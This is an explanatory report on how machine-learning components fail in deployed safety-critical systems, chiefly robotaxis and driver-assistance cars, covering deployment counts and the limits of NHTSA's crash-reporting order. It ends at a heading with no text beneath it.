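# Public evidence on machine-learning failures in deployed safety-critical systems, and how prototypes are assured before release

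## What a learned component is and what counts as its failure

A safety-critical system is a machine whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, ventilators, radiation therapy machines, train brakes and cars. Engineers traditionally wrote the software in these machines as explicit rules, which a colleague could read, compare with a requirement and test. Many of these machines now also contain learned components, parts whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data. For example, instead of writing rules that describe what a pedestrian looks like, people mark the pedestrians in a large collection of images, and a training program adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside a neural network until the network's outputs mostly match the marks.

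The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that training rarely reduces errors to zero. Even a network that makes no errors on its training images can get a new image wrong. Safety engineers have long experience with parts that wear out and code that contains bugs. A component that usually gives the right answer, for reasons nobody can determine by inspecting its internals, is a newer problem, and the word "failure" describes it poorly.

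### One camera frame, from lens to brakes

A self-driving car is travelling down a city street at dusk when one of its cameras captures a person standing at the kerb between two parked vans. The perception stage detects and classifies objects in the image, works out which parts of the road are free, and estimates where each object is and how fast it is moving. On many vehicles, it combines the image with readings from radar and from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Its output might be "pedestrian, 22 metres ahead, moving towards the road". The prediction stage forecasts where that person could be over the next several seconds, such as still at the kerb or in the lane. The planning stage then picks a path and a speed for the car, and the control stage converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) presents this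 chain as the classical design. It appeals to engineers because they can debug, improve or replace one stage without changing the others.

Machine learning is most established in perception. The typical architecture that the National Academies reproduce has eight separate computer-vision components in that stage, and the modules that merge sensor readings and locate the car on its map may be learned too. Prediction also relies heavily on learned models, because other road users follow social conventions as well as the laws of physics. Planning and control vary more, since engineers can build either with conventional methods or by training. Saying that a car "uses AI" therefore doesn't specify which of its decisions are made by learned components.

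A modular system is weak at the interfaces between its components. A perception network can score well on a detection benchmark whose metric has little to do with what the planner needs, and a prediction network can produce forecasts that the planner cannot use. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces end-to-end design to this problem. In its purest form, an end-to-end system is a single network that turns raw sensor data into steering commands, which is how Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes the systems of Tesla, Wayve and Waabi. Such a system has fewer parts, but *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes its lack of interpretability as a significant drawback. This makes failures harder to investigate. A modular car may have logged "pedestrian, 22 metres" at a given moment, which an investigator can check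 against the video, whereas a single network may never have produced such an entry.

Real products fall between the two. According to the survey of planning-oriented systems, "end-to-end" has become an overloaded term, because most systems that carry the label keep internal structure and only train the parts together around the final driving behaviour. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, describes two such parts in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025). One learned module fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, and another, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes. A further module turns their output into predictions about other road users and into driving actions, according to a slide in Tsui (2026), *ML at Waymo*. Waymo therefore uses learning at every stage, yet it told Axios that "just pure end-to-end systems are not able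 to meet our safety bar". Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* calls Waymo's design a hybrid, similar to what Tesla and Wayve describe. These are mostly companies' accounts of their own products, and Waymo has a commercial reason to stress how its design differs from pure end-to-end systems.

### Who is watching, and where the car may drive

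How much a mistake in the stack matters depends on who else is watching the road. The engineering society SAE International sorts vehicles into six levels:

- At Level 0 the human does all the driving.
- At Level 1 the car helps with steering or with speed, one at a time.
- At Level 2 it handles both while the driver supervises throughout. Lane keeping and lane-change assistance in today's cars belong here.
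- At Level 3 the car does the whole driving task in certain conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over on request.
- At Level 4 it needs no human within its limits.
- At Level 5 it has no such limits.

Engineers call a system at Levels 3 to 5 an automated driving system (ADS). The distinction between Level 2 and Level 3 matters most for reading crash records, because the human is officially the safeguard against the machine's mistakes at Level 2, while an ADS has to detect and correct its own, at least until a Level 3 driver has taken over.

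The "limits" and "conditions" in these definitions are called the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as freeways in daytime and good weather. A car needs a way to detect that it has left that domain. It can check its position by satellite, but it may have to use its cameras to judge fog or failing light. The National Academies point out that if a learned component makes that judgment, the check will sometimes be wrong too.

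### Three things that "failure" can mean

A component error is a wrong output of a learned component, whether or not anything bad follows. A system failure is unsafe behaviour of the whole machine, whichever part caused it. A functional insufficiency is unsafe behaviour that occurs because a system's design or training does not cover the situation, even though the system works as built. Three invented cases illustrate the differences.

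In the first case, the camera network misses the person between the vans, but the lidar detects a solid object in the same place and the car brakes. This is a component error without a system failure. There is no crash, and probably nobody outside the company will hear of the error.

In the second case, every network works correctly, and the car detects the pedestrian and predicts that she will cross. But the planner, which programmers wrote by hand, has a bug. When it computes a swerve, it checks the next lane for cars but not bicycles, and the car hits a cyclist. This is a system failure in which no learned component erred. If the planner had been a trained network, the same swerve would also have been a component error, though a bystander could not have seen the difference.

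In the third case, two removal men carry a large mirror across the street at an angle. The training data contain no mirrors in the road. The camera network classifies part of the mirror as open road because it reflects open road. The laser pulses bounce off sideways, so the laser sensor registers free space, and the car keeps its speed. Every part works as designed, so this is a functional insufficiency. It is also a system failure that began with a component error, since the "open road" output was wrong. The three notions can apply to the same event because a component error is a wrong output, a system failure is a behaviour of the whole machine, and a functional insufficiency is a reason for that behaviour.

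Older safety terms are hard to apply to learned components. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in *AC 25.1309-1B*, its guidance on airliner systems, defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part "no longer functions as intended". It reserves "error" for human mistakes, such as those in a requirement or a design. When a trained network misses a pedestrian, its parameters are the same as they were a second earlier, and there may be no mistake in any line of code. The car industry now has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for risks that arise when a system operates as intended but meets a situation beyond its capabilities. It complements the functional safety standards, which deal with faults.

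### A specification made of examples

Judging an output wrong requires a specification of what would have been right. A conventional component has a written specification. The National Academies observe that for a learned component, the specification "is a set of training examples". That set can never be complete, because nobody can collect every possible camera image in combination with every possible lidar scan. Engineers therefore rely on an assumption of smoothness, that an input between two training examples should get an answer between theirs. This assumption often holds, but nobody can prove that it does, because nobody can define in terms of pixels what it means for a picture to contain a car.

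The training examples can also be faulty, because annotators sometimes draw a box in the wrong place or forget one. Sometimes a network learns a feature that merely accompanies the right answer, as when a system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. That system did well on its training pictures but never did what people wanted, so whether it failed depends on the standard used. The same ambiguity can arise after a crash, when a manufacturer says the software performed as designed and an injured person says it failed. Both are correct because they are judging it by different standards.

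Designers set an accuracy target for each learned component by weighing the cost of more data against the cost of catching mistakes elsewhere in the machine. A target below 100 percent permits some misses, so a single miss may be within specification. Only a rate of misses higher than the target allows can violate it.

A component's accuracy can also fall when the data it receives in use differ from the data it was trained on, a mismatch engineers call distribution shift. The National Academies give three causes. First, the training data may include few examples of some intended conditions, so that a network trained on clean, well-lit stop signs performs poorly on the same signs in harsh weather. Second, the data may come from a simulator, which is often the only way to get enough rare and dangerous scenes, but simulated scenes differ from real streets. Third, the mix of cases may change.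 Training usually minimises average error, which sacrifices some accuracy on rare cases to improve accuracy on common ones. If an imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients is then used at a hospital with many military veterans or rural patients, the formerly rare cases become common and the error rate rises, although the software is unchanged.

A driving system therefore has two boundaries, the operational design domain, which its makers can write down, and the region its training data cover, which they can only estimate. The mirror on the street is inside the design domain but outside the region covered by the training data. A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs would help, and engineers do build them, but it has to learn from examples of unfamiliar inputs, and nobody can check before deployment that those examples resemble the ones the system will meet.

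### 97 percent against one in a billion

The National Academies report that the best computer-vision algorithm classifies 97.0 percent of images correctly on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. They compare this with a common baseline for safety-critical systems, an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. They conclude that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap between 97.0 and 99.9999999 percent.

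The comparison is flawed. The 97.0 percent figure from Tan and Le's *EfficientNet* (2019) is the share of images for which the true label was among the network's five best guesses. The first guess was right 84.3 percent of the time, and a car has to act on something closer to a first guess. ImageNet accuracy also counts harmless and harmful mistakes equally.

The bigger problem is that the two figures use different units. An ImageNet score is a rate per image, whereas engineers normally state the one in a billion per hour of operation. For the FAA, it is the average probability per flight hour of a catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. Converting between the two requires assumptions. If a camera delivers ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, a 3 percent error rate means about 1,080 wrong frames every hour. If each wrong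 frame caused a catastrophe, a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would allow roughly three wrong frames in a hundred trillion, and the gap would be far wider than the committee's figures suggest. But nearly all wrong frames cause no harm, because the next frame or another sensor corrects them, or because the mislabelled object was a litter bin well off the road. The true gap could be almost any size, depending on how often a wrong frame leads to harm, which ImageNet does not measure. It is also not obvious that a robotaxi should meet an airliner's number, since a society tolerates different levels of risk from different kinds of machine.

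The committee's practical conclusion still holds. A component that makes hundreds of mistakes an hour, or even one a day, is suitable only for a machine that tolerates them. Aviation has long taken the same view of ordinary hardware. The FAA tells designers to assume that any single element will fail, however unlikely that is, and to ensure that the failure is not catastrophic. Designers usually do this through redundancy, which means having more than one independent way to do the job. If a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss one pedestrian in a thousand, for unrelated reasons, both will miss the same person about once in a million encounters.

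That calculation is valid only if the failures are unrelated. The mirror fooled the camera and the laser together. Two networks trained on the same images may share the same blind spot, in which case multiplying their failure probabilities gives a reassuring but meaningless number. Under the FAA's rules, failures count as a single failure unless they can be shown to be independent. The National Academies' other proposed remedy is for the component to report how uncertain it is, so that the car can slow down and look again. That helps only if the reported uncertainty is accurate, and engineers have to calibrate it on data resembling what the car will meet, so distribution shift is a problem here too.

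Redundancy also limits what outsiders see, because a well-protected machine can make frequent component errors but seldom have a system failure, and mainly the system failures become public. Crashes do sometimes expose a learned component. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software repeatedly reclassified her. More often, a reader has only a short description of a collision, or none at all, and must work out whether a learned component failed and in which sense. The reader must also ask whether companies and regulators publish so little because failures are few, because few such machines are in use, or because the details stay private. Finally, the reader needs to know what the developer did before release to justify putting the vehicle on the road, from testing single components to making a safety case, the structured argument that the whole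 system is acceptably safe.

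## Finding out where learned components are in service

A sector that has not deployed learned components cannot have field failures of them, however open its companies are. A reader therefore needs a census of deployment before asking what companies keep private. For each use, the census should record what the component does, how much authority it has, how many units are in service at a stated date, and how anyone outside the company knows that it is learned. The first two are usually easy to find, but outsiders are often guessing that a component is learned.

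### Advising, supervised or acting alone

A learned component advises if nothing moves until a person acts on its output. Much of the machine learning in surgical robotics is advisory. According to the National Academies, it mostly interprets images and video, for example to identify organs or track the surgeon's instruments. A component acts under supervision if it moves the machine itself while a person watches and has to correct its mistakes, as in every Level 2 car. It acts alone if nobody is responsible for noticing a mistake in time.

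You can't tell from a service's name which of these applies. In Dallas, Uber customers can hail a robotaxi run by the startup Avride. Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* describes a federal investigation into 16 Avride crashes. A human was monitoring the system in all 16, so for the census that service was supervised.

It can be hard to tell whether a truck is acting alone or being supervised. Aurora, which hauls freight on highways in Texas and neighbouring states, launched a driverless service and then put a person back in the cab. *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3*, in Transport Topics, reports that the truck maker Paccar had asked for an observer in its vehicles, and that Aurora's chief executive said the system did not need one. The truck was acting alone if the observer had no duty to intervene,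 but supervised if the observer would in practice have grabbed the wheel. An outsider can't tell which, so the entry should state both the company's description and who was in the cab.

### Counting cars

Level 2 systems are by far the largest group. Ford said in 2025 that 2.5 million vehicles had BlueCruise, its hands-free highway system (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes*). In December 2023 Tesla agreed to recall 2 million vehicles to add safeguards to Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. That makes about 4.5 million equipped cars from two manufacturers. Some owners rarely or never switch the feature on, but even a small fraction of these cars would be a large deployment.

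Robotaxi fleets are about a thousand times smaller, and they are harder to count because operators treat fleet size as a commercial secret. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, notes that Waymo keeps its exact numbers private, although it was running a commercial service in 13 metropolitan areas by September 2026. Recall filings provide vehicle counts, because a manufacturer must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, how many units a recall covers. Waymo can give a precise count because it owns every car.

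NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), from May, lists up to 3,791 Waymo vehicles capable of driverless operation. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from July, lists 3,871. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November. The fleet therefore grew by about 18 percent between the May and November filings.

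The July figure belongs to a different series because it covers only fifth-generation vehicles able to drive on freeways without a human. Recall and investigation figures cover only the affected vehicles, which may be fewer than the fleet. In November NHTSA opened a query into how Waymo cars behave near school buses, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* puts its scope at nearly 3,000 vehicles. Treating that number as the fleet size would wrongly suggest that Waymo's fleet had shrunk by a third.

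A car capable of driverless operation may be sitting in a depot, so ride counts help show whether such cars are in service. California's utilities regulator collects these counts, and *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September 2026. That is about 51,000 a day, too many for a token fleet to provide.

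Tesla's numbers are less certain. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the opening document of an audit, records that Tesla began commercial service with "a small number" of Cybercabs in Austin on 3 September 2026. The Cybercab is a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, so no occupant can supervise it in the usual way. The same document estimates a population of 1,000 Cybercabs, evidently more than were in service that day.

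Texas offers a better source. Companies have needed state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially there since May 2026, and *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026), from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV), points the public to a page for looking up operators. Enthusiasts copy the vehicle lists daily. Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y* counted 1,556 Tesla robotaxis on 25 November, up from 739 on 9 October. AI tools produced part of the article, but its count of 1,507 a week earlier matches Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), which also gives 1,321 for Waymo in Texas. Tesla then added 285 Cybercabs in one day, bringing its Cybercab total to 1,107, according to Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026).

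Riders had logged only 518 of those 1,107. They don't log every car they see, so the number in service could be anywhere between the two figures. Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) notes that the register omits the city where each car works, the number of rides, and whether a safety person is aboard. TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* explains that operators add and delete their own vehicles on the register, and that individually owned vehicles in personal use need no authorisation. Teslarati reports that Tesla plans to deliver the first privately owned Cybercabs in December. Unless the rules change, these cars won't appear on the register, and the best public source on driverless cars in Texas will become less complete as they spread.

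### Trucks, and robotaxis in China

The driverless truck fleet is much smaller by comparison. Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports that the company had 10 driverless trucks in December 2025 and deliberately reduced the number early in 2026 while it prepared new hardware. By October it was running about 30, according to Al Bayan's *شاحنات بلا سائق تغزو طرق أميركا.. والأغرب أنها «أكثر تهذيباً»*, an Arabic retelling of a *Wall Street Journal* report. The evidence that these trucks use learning is Aurora's own description of its design as "verifiable AI", meaning learned models constrained by fixed rules.

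Much of the coverage gives a larger number. Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) promised more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* shows that in late October, with about nine weeks of the year left, the company still expected 200 but didn't expect to be producing 20 trucks a week until early December. Even at that rate, going from 30 trucks to 200 would take eight and a half weeks. Whether or not Aurora meets the target, it doesn't belong in a count of units in service. Neither does Waymo's reported plan for 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, which Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026) relays from the news site Semafor.

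China's robotaxi fleets are similar in size to the American ones, though the figures here are a year older and are best read as minimums. Baidu said in May 2025 that its Apollo Go service had more than 1,000 driverless vehicles worldwide. Pony.ai reported 961 robotaxis that November and planned to have more than 3,000 by the end of 2026. Both companies are listed in the United States, and foreign readers can update these numbers most easily from their investor reports. Permission to run without a safety operator varies by city, since companies usually begin with one aboard and remove that person later.

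### Why passenger aircraft are nearly empty of learned control

An automatic landing is not evidence that an aircraft has a learned component, because airliners have landed themselves in fog since the 1960s using control laws that engineers wrote. Learned components have flown in tests. In 2020 Airbus finished a series of flights in which an A350 used image recognition to taxi, take off and land. The National Academies describe a racing drone whose controller, trained by trial and error, beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the racetrack, human champions easily outperformed it.

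At the end of 2025, neither the FAA nor its European counterpart, EASA, had announced approval of a learned component with control authority (the power to move the aircraft itself) for a passenger aircraft. To find out whether either agency has approved one since then, readers can check the special conditions that both publish when an aircraft has a feature their existing rules do not cover, and then the aircraft's type certificate.

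Approval may have been slow because the guidance available at that date was incomplete. EASA sorts learned applications into three levels: assisting a human, teaming with a human, and advanced automation. Its March 2024 concept paper covers only the first two, and only components whose training ends before they enter service. EASA put its first formal regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI out for comment in November 2025. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA also separates systems with frozen parameters from systems that keep learning in use, and favours starting with lower-risk applications. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation electronics standards, has been writing a process standard for learned components, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, which was still a draft in 2025. Without an accepted standard, each applicant has to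 negotiate with the agency over what evidence is enough.

A new standard also has to solve a technical problem. Under DO-178C, the established standard for airborne software, developers of the most critical code trace each requirement to the lines that implement it and show that their tests exercise every decision in those lines. A neural network passes such a test almost trivially, because its code is a short routine that multiplies and adds numbers, and a single input may run through all of it. The parameters determine the behaviour that matters, and no line-by-line requirements exist for them. Given this problem and the one-in-a-billion limit on catastrophic failures, a manufacturer has little reason to replace a conventional control law that already works. Early approvals are therefore most likely for functions that conventional code does badly, such as spotting other aircraft in a camera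 image, with a pilot deciding what to do.

### Trains and factory robots

As in aviation, the most automated machines in rail mostly don't use learned components. Driverless metros, such as the one Lille opened in 1983, run on closed tracks under signalling whose rules engineers can write down completely, and they don't need to recognise pedestrians. Learned components are more common in advisory systems, such as cameras that warn a driver of obstacles and tools that inspect track. On open railway lines, a driverless train would have to rely on learned components for control, because something has to watch the track. The German research project safe.trAIn began studying how to assure learned obstacle detection for driverless regional trains in 2022, which indicates that the method was not yet settled. No public register counts these systems, so this assessment of rail is based on how the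 trains work and is weaker than one based on a count.

Industrial robots present the opposite difficulty. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.66 million in use worldwide in 2024, but nobody publishes how many have a learned component. The total can't stand in for that number, because most of these robots repeat movements that a technician programmed, often behind a fence. Some use learned vision to pick loose parts from a bin, and in those the network decides where the arm goes. The functions that stop the arm when a person comes near normally rely on light curtains, laser scanners and force limits with conventional logic. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at the upper three of its four safety levels. A picking error may therefore drop a part, while the fence or scanner protects the worker.

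### When the label "learned" is a guess

Companies rarely state which functions are learned, and regulators rarely ask. Texas requires applicants to acknowledge, among other things, that their vehicles can obey traffic law, have a recording device, can reach a safe state if the driving system fails, and carry insurance. None of the required acknowledgments concerns learned components. In its July recall filing with NHTSA, Waymo named the faulty component as the "5th Generation Automated Driving System", which is the whole driving system, and left the field for the cause blank. The remedy improves "the recognition of freeway construction zones" and changes how the car ranks those zones against other hazards. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures. Recognition sounds like part of perception, which Waymo says it learns from data, but an outsider can't tell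 which of these changes involved retraining a network.

The best evidence is a technical description in which the developer says that a specific function was trained, as Waymo has done for its sensor fusion. An inference from the hardware is weaker but often reasonable. A car that detects lane markings and other vehicles with a camera almost certainly uses a trained network, and for BlueCruise this inference may be the only evidence a reader has. The word "AI" in an advertisement is very weak evidence, since marketers also apply it to ordinary rule-based software.

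Even a correct entry goes out of date. Waymo began sending out the new software for the July recall on 16 June 2026, and all its driverless vehicles had it by 29 June, so a description of their learned components from May may not fit the same cars in July. The cars' task can also change. Waymo stopped all freeway driving in the United States in November, after California barred its cars from freeways in the state. This narrowed the task of thousands of cars without changing the fleet count. Each entry therefore needs a date and, where the company gives one, a software version.

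The table applies the four questions to each sector. Its verdicts concern only deployment. A "no" means that enough machines are in service for failures to be expected, so any lack of public failure reports must have another explanation.

| Use | What the learned part does | Authority | Units and date | How outsiders know it is learned | Could limited deployment explain silence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
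| Level 2 cars | Detects lanes and vehicles; in some cars also steers | Supervised | 2.5 million with BlueCruise (2025); 2 million in Tesla's Autopilot recall (2023) | Mostly inference from the cameras | No |
| Waymo robotaxis | Perception, prediction and planning | Alone | 4,488 (November 2026) | Company's technical descriptions | No |
| Tesla Cybercabs | Whole driving task | Alone | 1,107 registered, at least 518 seen by riders (November 2026) | Company and press descriptions | Partly: service is three months old |
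| Driverless trucks | Perception and driving decisions | Alone, sometimes with an observer | About 30 at Aurora (October 2026) | Company's description | Yes |
| Chinese robotaxis | Perception and driving decisions | Alone or supervised, by city | Over 1,000 at Baidu, 961 at Pony.ai (2025) | Company descriptions | No |
| Passenger aircraft | Flight control | None announced as certified | None known (end of 2025) | Certification documents | Yes, for control |
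| Rail | Obstacle warning, track inspection | Mostly advising | No public count | Supplier and project descriptions | Probably, for control |
| Industrial robots | Vision for picking parts | Alone, behind conventional safeguards | Unknown share of 4.66 million (2024) | Supplier descriptions | Cannot be judged without the share |

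## Reading the crash reports that companies must file

The largest public collection of crash reports on automated driving systems (ADS) and Level 2 driver assistance comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving either technology. NHTSA first issued the order in 2021, when the agency had few timely sources on such crashes. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025.

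### Which crashes a company has to report

The order binds only the 106 companies it names, which include carmakers, software developers and fleet operators, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. Drivers and owners have no duty to report. The order covers prototypes, and it treats a system as an ADS if its developer intends it to become one, even with a safety operator at the wheel. The census classed Avride's cars in Dallas as supervised, but they fall under the order's stricter ADS rules.

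A company must report a crash only if it meets three conditions. First, an impact on a public road in the United States must cause, or allegedly cause, damage or injury. The company's car doesn't have to touch anything. If it brakes hard and two cars behind it collide, it counts as involved once someone alleges that its braking contributed.

Second, the system must have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. Even a failed attempt to switch it on counts. A car going 60 miles an hour travels half a mile in 30 seconds. This window includes crashes in which the driver took over just before the impact, perhaps because the system was about to make a mistake, so a report doesn't establish that the automation was driving when the car hit something.

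The third condition is severity, and here the thresholds for the two kinds of system differ.

| Worst outcome of the crash | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a person taken to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a vulnerable road user struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Within five days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | Monthly | No report |
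| Less damage, but the car hit another vehicle or an object, or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly | No report |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |
| A near miss | No report | No report |

A vulnerable road user is anyone who is not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, such as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a motorcyclist. An air bag deployment or a tow counts for any vehicle in the crash. The five days start when the company learns of the crash, and monthly reports are due by the 15th of the following month. If the company later learns something materially new about a crash covered by the five-day rule, such as a worse injury, it must file an update.

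Earlier versions of the order also required companies to report every ADS crash, however slight, and Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. Companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* calls the loss of the tow-away reports the most notable cut. That cut should produce a drop in Level 2 reports in June 2025 that is unrelated to safety. NHTSA also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, which lowers the number of reports without changing the number of crashes.

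Companies also no longer have to file a monthly report when they have no crashes to declare, a cut that attracted less attention. Under the old rule, a company could be penalized for falsely reporting that it had none. Now, a month without a filing could mean that there was no crash, that the company never heard of one, or that it failed to report one.

NHTSA dropped minor ADS crashes from the reporting requirement because many of them involved another driver hitting a stationary car. That is sensible if the aim is to find defects quickly, but stopping can itself be the mistake, for example when a robotaxi misreads a traffic cone and halts in a live lane. NHTSA accepts that automation can contribute to a crash while the car is stationary, and it relies on the severity rules to catch the worse cases.

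### Nine thousand reports a year

US law requires agencies to estimate the paperwork involved in collecting information. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), a notice from May, estimates 5,425 ADS crash reports a year, made up of 2,810 five-day reports and 2,615 monthly reports. It estimates 3,704 reports for Level 2. NHTSA first calls the Level 2 figure a high-end estimate, but later in the notice says it matches the number of reports received under the revised rules. These figures are forecasts for budgeting staff time and shouldn't be cited as counts of crashes.

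Level 2 cars outnumber robotaxis by roughly a thousand to one, yet NHTSA expects more reports about ADS. This is partly because an ADS operator has to report a scraped bumper and a Level 2 manufacturer doesn't (see the table above). But the five-day reports, for which the criteria are nearly the same, still come to 2,810 against 3,704. Robotaxis drive all day, which explains some of the remaining disproportion. The rest may be due to crashes that Level 2 manufacturers never hear about.

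NHTSA received fourteen comments on its plan to continue the order, and decided in May 2026 to keep it unchanged. It declined to add requirements for mileage, near misses or independent verification, and rejected one commenter's request to drop Level 2 systems. It argued that the order is an early-warning mechanism for finding defects and was not meant to support like-for-like comparisons between companies. If a report looks worrying, NHTSA can demand mileage and other details in an investigation. This is a fair defence of the order as a tool for NHTSA, but it doesn't help outsiders, who have only the public file and can't demand those details.

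The order runs for three years from April 2025. NHTSA wants to make it a permanent regulation, and Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* reports that the agency announced this plan while the previous version was still in force. The May 2026 notice still describes the rule as planned. In September the Department of Transportation promised continued oversight of crash reporting in a national strategy that creates no new obligations, according to Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles*. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), dated 19 November, covers a new proposal on lights for automated vehicles but mentions none on crash reports. The 2025 version therefore appears to still apply.

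### What is in a report, and what a company may hide

A report identifies the company, the make, model and year of the car, and the month of the crash. It records how the car was moving before the crash, what it hit, the road type and surface condition, the worst alleged injury, whether air bags deployed, and whether police investigated. The form includes a free-text narrative of what happened but has no field for whether a machine-learning component erred. A company may volunteer that in the narrative, but it has little reason to, and its engineers may not know five days after a crash.

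Companies can ask NHTSA to treat three fields as confidential business information:

- the version of the automation feature
- whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain
- the narrative

These are the fields a reader most needs for judging the technology. Without the version, it is hard to tell whether a crash happened before or after a software fix. Waymo updated its whole driverless fleet in about two weeks in June 2026, so even knowing the month of a crash may not be enough. The design-domain field shows whether the crash happened in conditions the company had designed the system for. A crash outside those conditions raises the question of why the system was driving there at all. Without the narrative, there is usually no account of how the crash came about.

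To withhold a field, the company ticks a box beside it. In the narrative, it puts brackets around the passages it wants to withhold. It also has to send NHTSA a request that justifies the claim. NHTSA tells companies to keep these claims narrow, but it withholds the material until its chief counsel has ruled, according to *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where it publishes the data. So NHTSA may not yet have ruled on a redaction that appears in the public file.

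Consumer Reports' 2026 submission, *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, accepts that some technical details are trade secrets but argues that details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. NHTSA replied that federal law binds it, that it can't show the redacted text even to state governments, and that it will keep reviewing what companies mark as confidential. I think the legal point is weaker than it sounds, because NHTSA itself chose which fields companies can claim are confidential.

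### A company reports only what it hears about

A company must report a crash once it has "notice" of it, which the order defines broadly. Notice can come from vehicle data, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a newspaper article, and the company must report even if it hasn't verified the facts. But it has no duty to look for crashes. A robotaxi operator owns its cars and receives data from them continuously, so it will learn of nearly every collision. A Level 2 car usually belongs to a private owner, and it may record little about the driver-assistance system and transmit nothing. If the owner crashes and never mentions that the system was on, the manufacturer can comply with the order without reporting the crash.

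NHTSA warns on its data page that a manufacturer with good telemetry, or data sent automatically by its cars, may report more crashes than one without it because it knows about more of them. Ranking manufacturers by number of reports therefore partly reflects differences in their telemetry.

Consumer Reports calls the notice rule a significant weakness. It cites Ford, which collected data from its cars to evaluate its own system but learned of one fatal BlueCruise crash from a social media post two weeks later, and of another from federal investigators after a month. Consumer Reports wants manufacturers that are technically able to receive such data to be required to identify and report crashes. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, pointing out that notice can come from any source, not only telemetry. That is true, but Consumer Reports was complaining about crashes that manufacturers don't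 hear about from any source. Its proposal would still leave out manufacturers whose cars send no data, and might give them a reason not to add that capability.

### Two Tesla reports

The coded fields for a Tesla robotaxi incident in Dallas in September 2026 make it look like a serious accident, because they record a crash with a fixed object and a minor injury with hospitalisation. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, which copies the entry from NHTSA's data, also includes the narrative. According to the narrative, the car drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 miles an hour with two riders aboard, one of whom alleged that they had sought medical care.

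A reader can conclude from this narrative that the ADS was driving, that the "fixed object" was a pothole, and that the injury is an allegation. The narrative does not establish whether a learned component failed, because it is consistent with three explanations. The camera network may have missed the pothole, which would be a component error. The system may have detected the pothole and treated it as safe to cross, as human drivers do every day. Or Tesla may never have trained the system to treat potholes as hazards, which would be a functional insufficiency.

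The second crash happened in Austin in January 2026, when Tesla was still asking NHTSA to redact parts of its robotaxi reports. With the narrative hidden, the remaining fields could show the month and severity of the crash, that a Tesla had hit something, and that its ADS had been engaged within the 30-second window. Many readers would have blamed the crash on Tesla's software.

The narrative became public in May. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, reports that a remote operator took control of the car and drove it into a temporary barricade at about 9 miles an hour. In a similar crash in July 2025, a remote operator drove a robotaxi up a kerb and into a metal fence after the safety monitor in the car had asked for help. The software may well have been stuck, so there could be a functional insufficiency behind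 the human error, but the published details don't settle that. The narrative, which Tesla could withhold, still completely changes the reading of the first crash because it shows that a person was driving at the moment of impact.

### Counting reports by company

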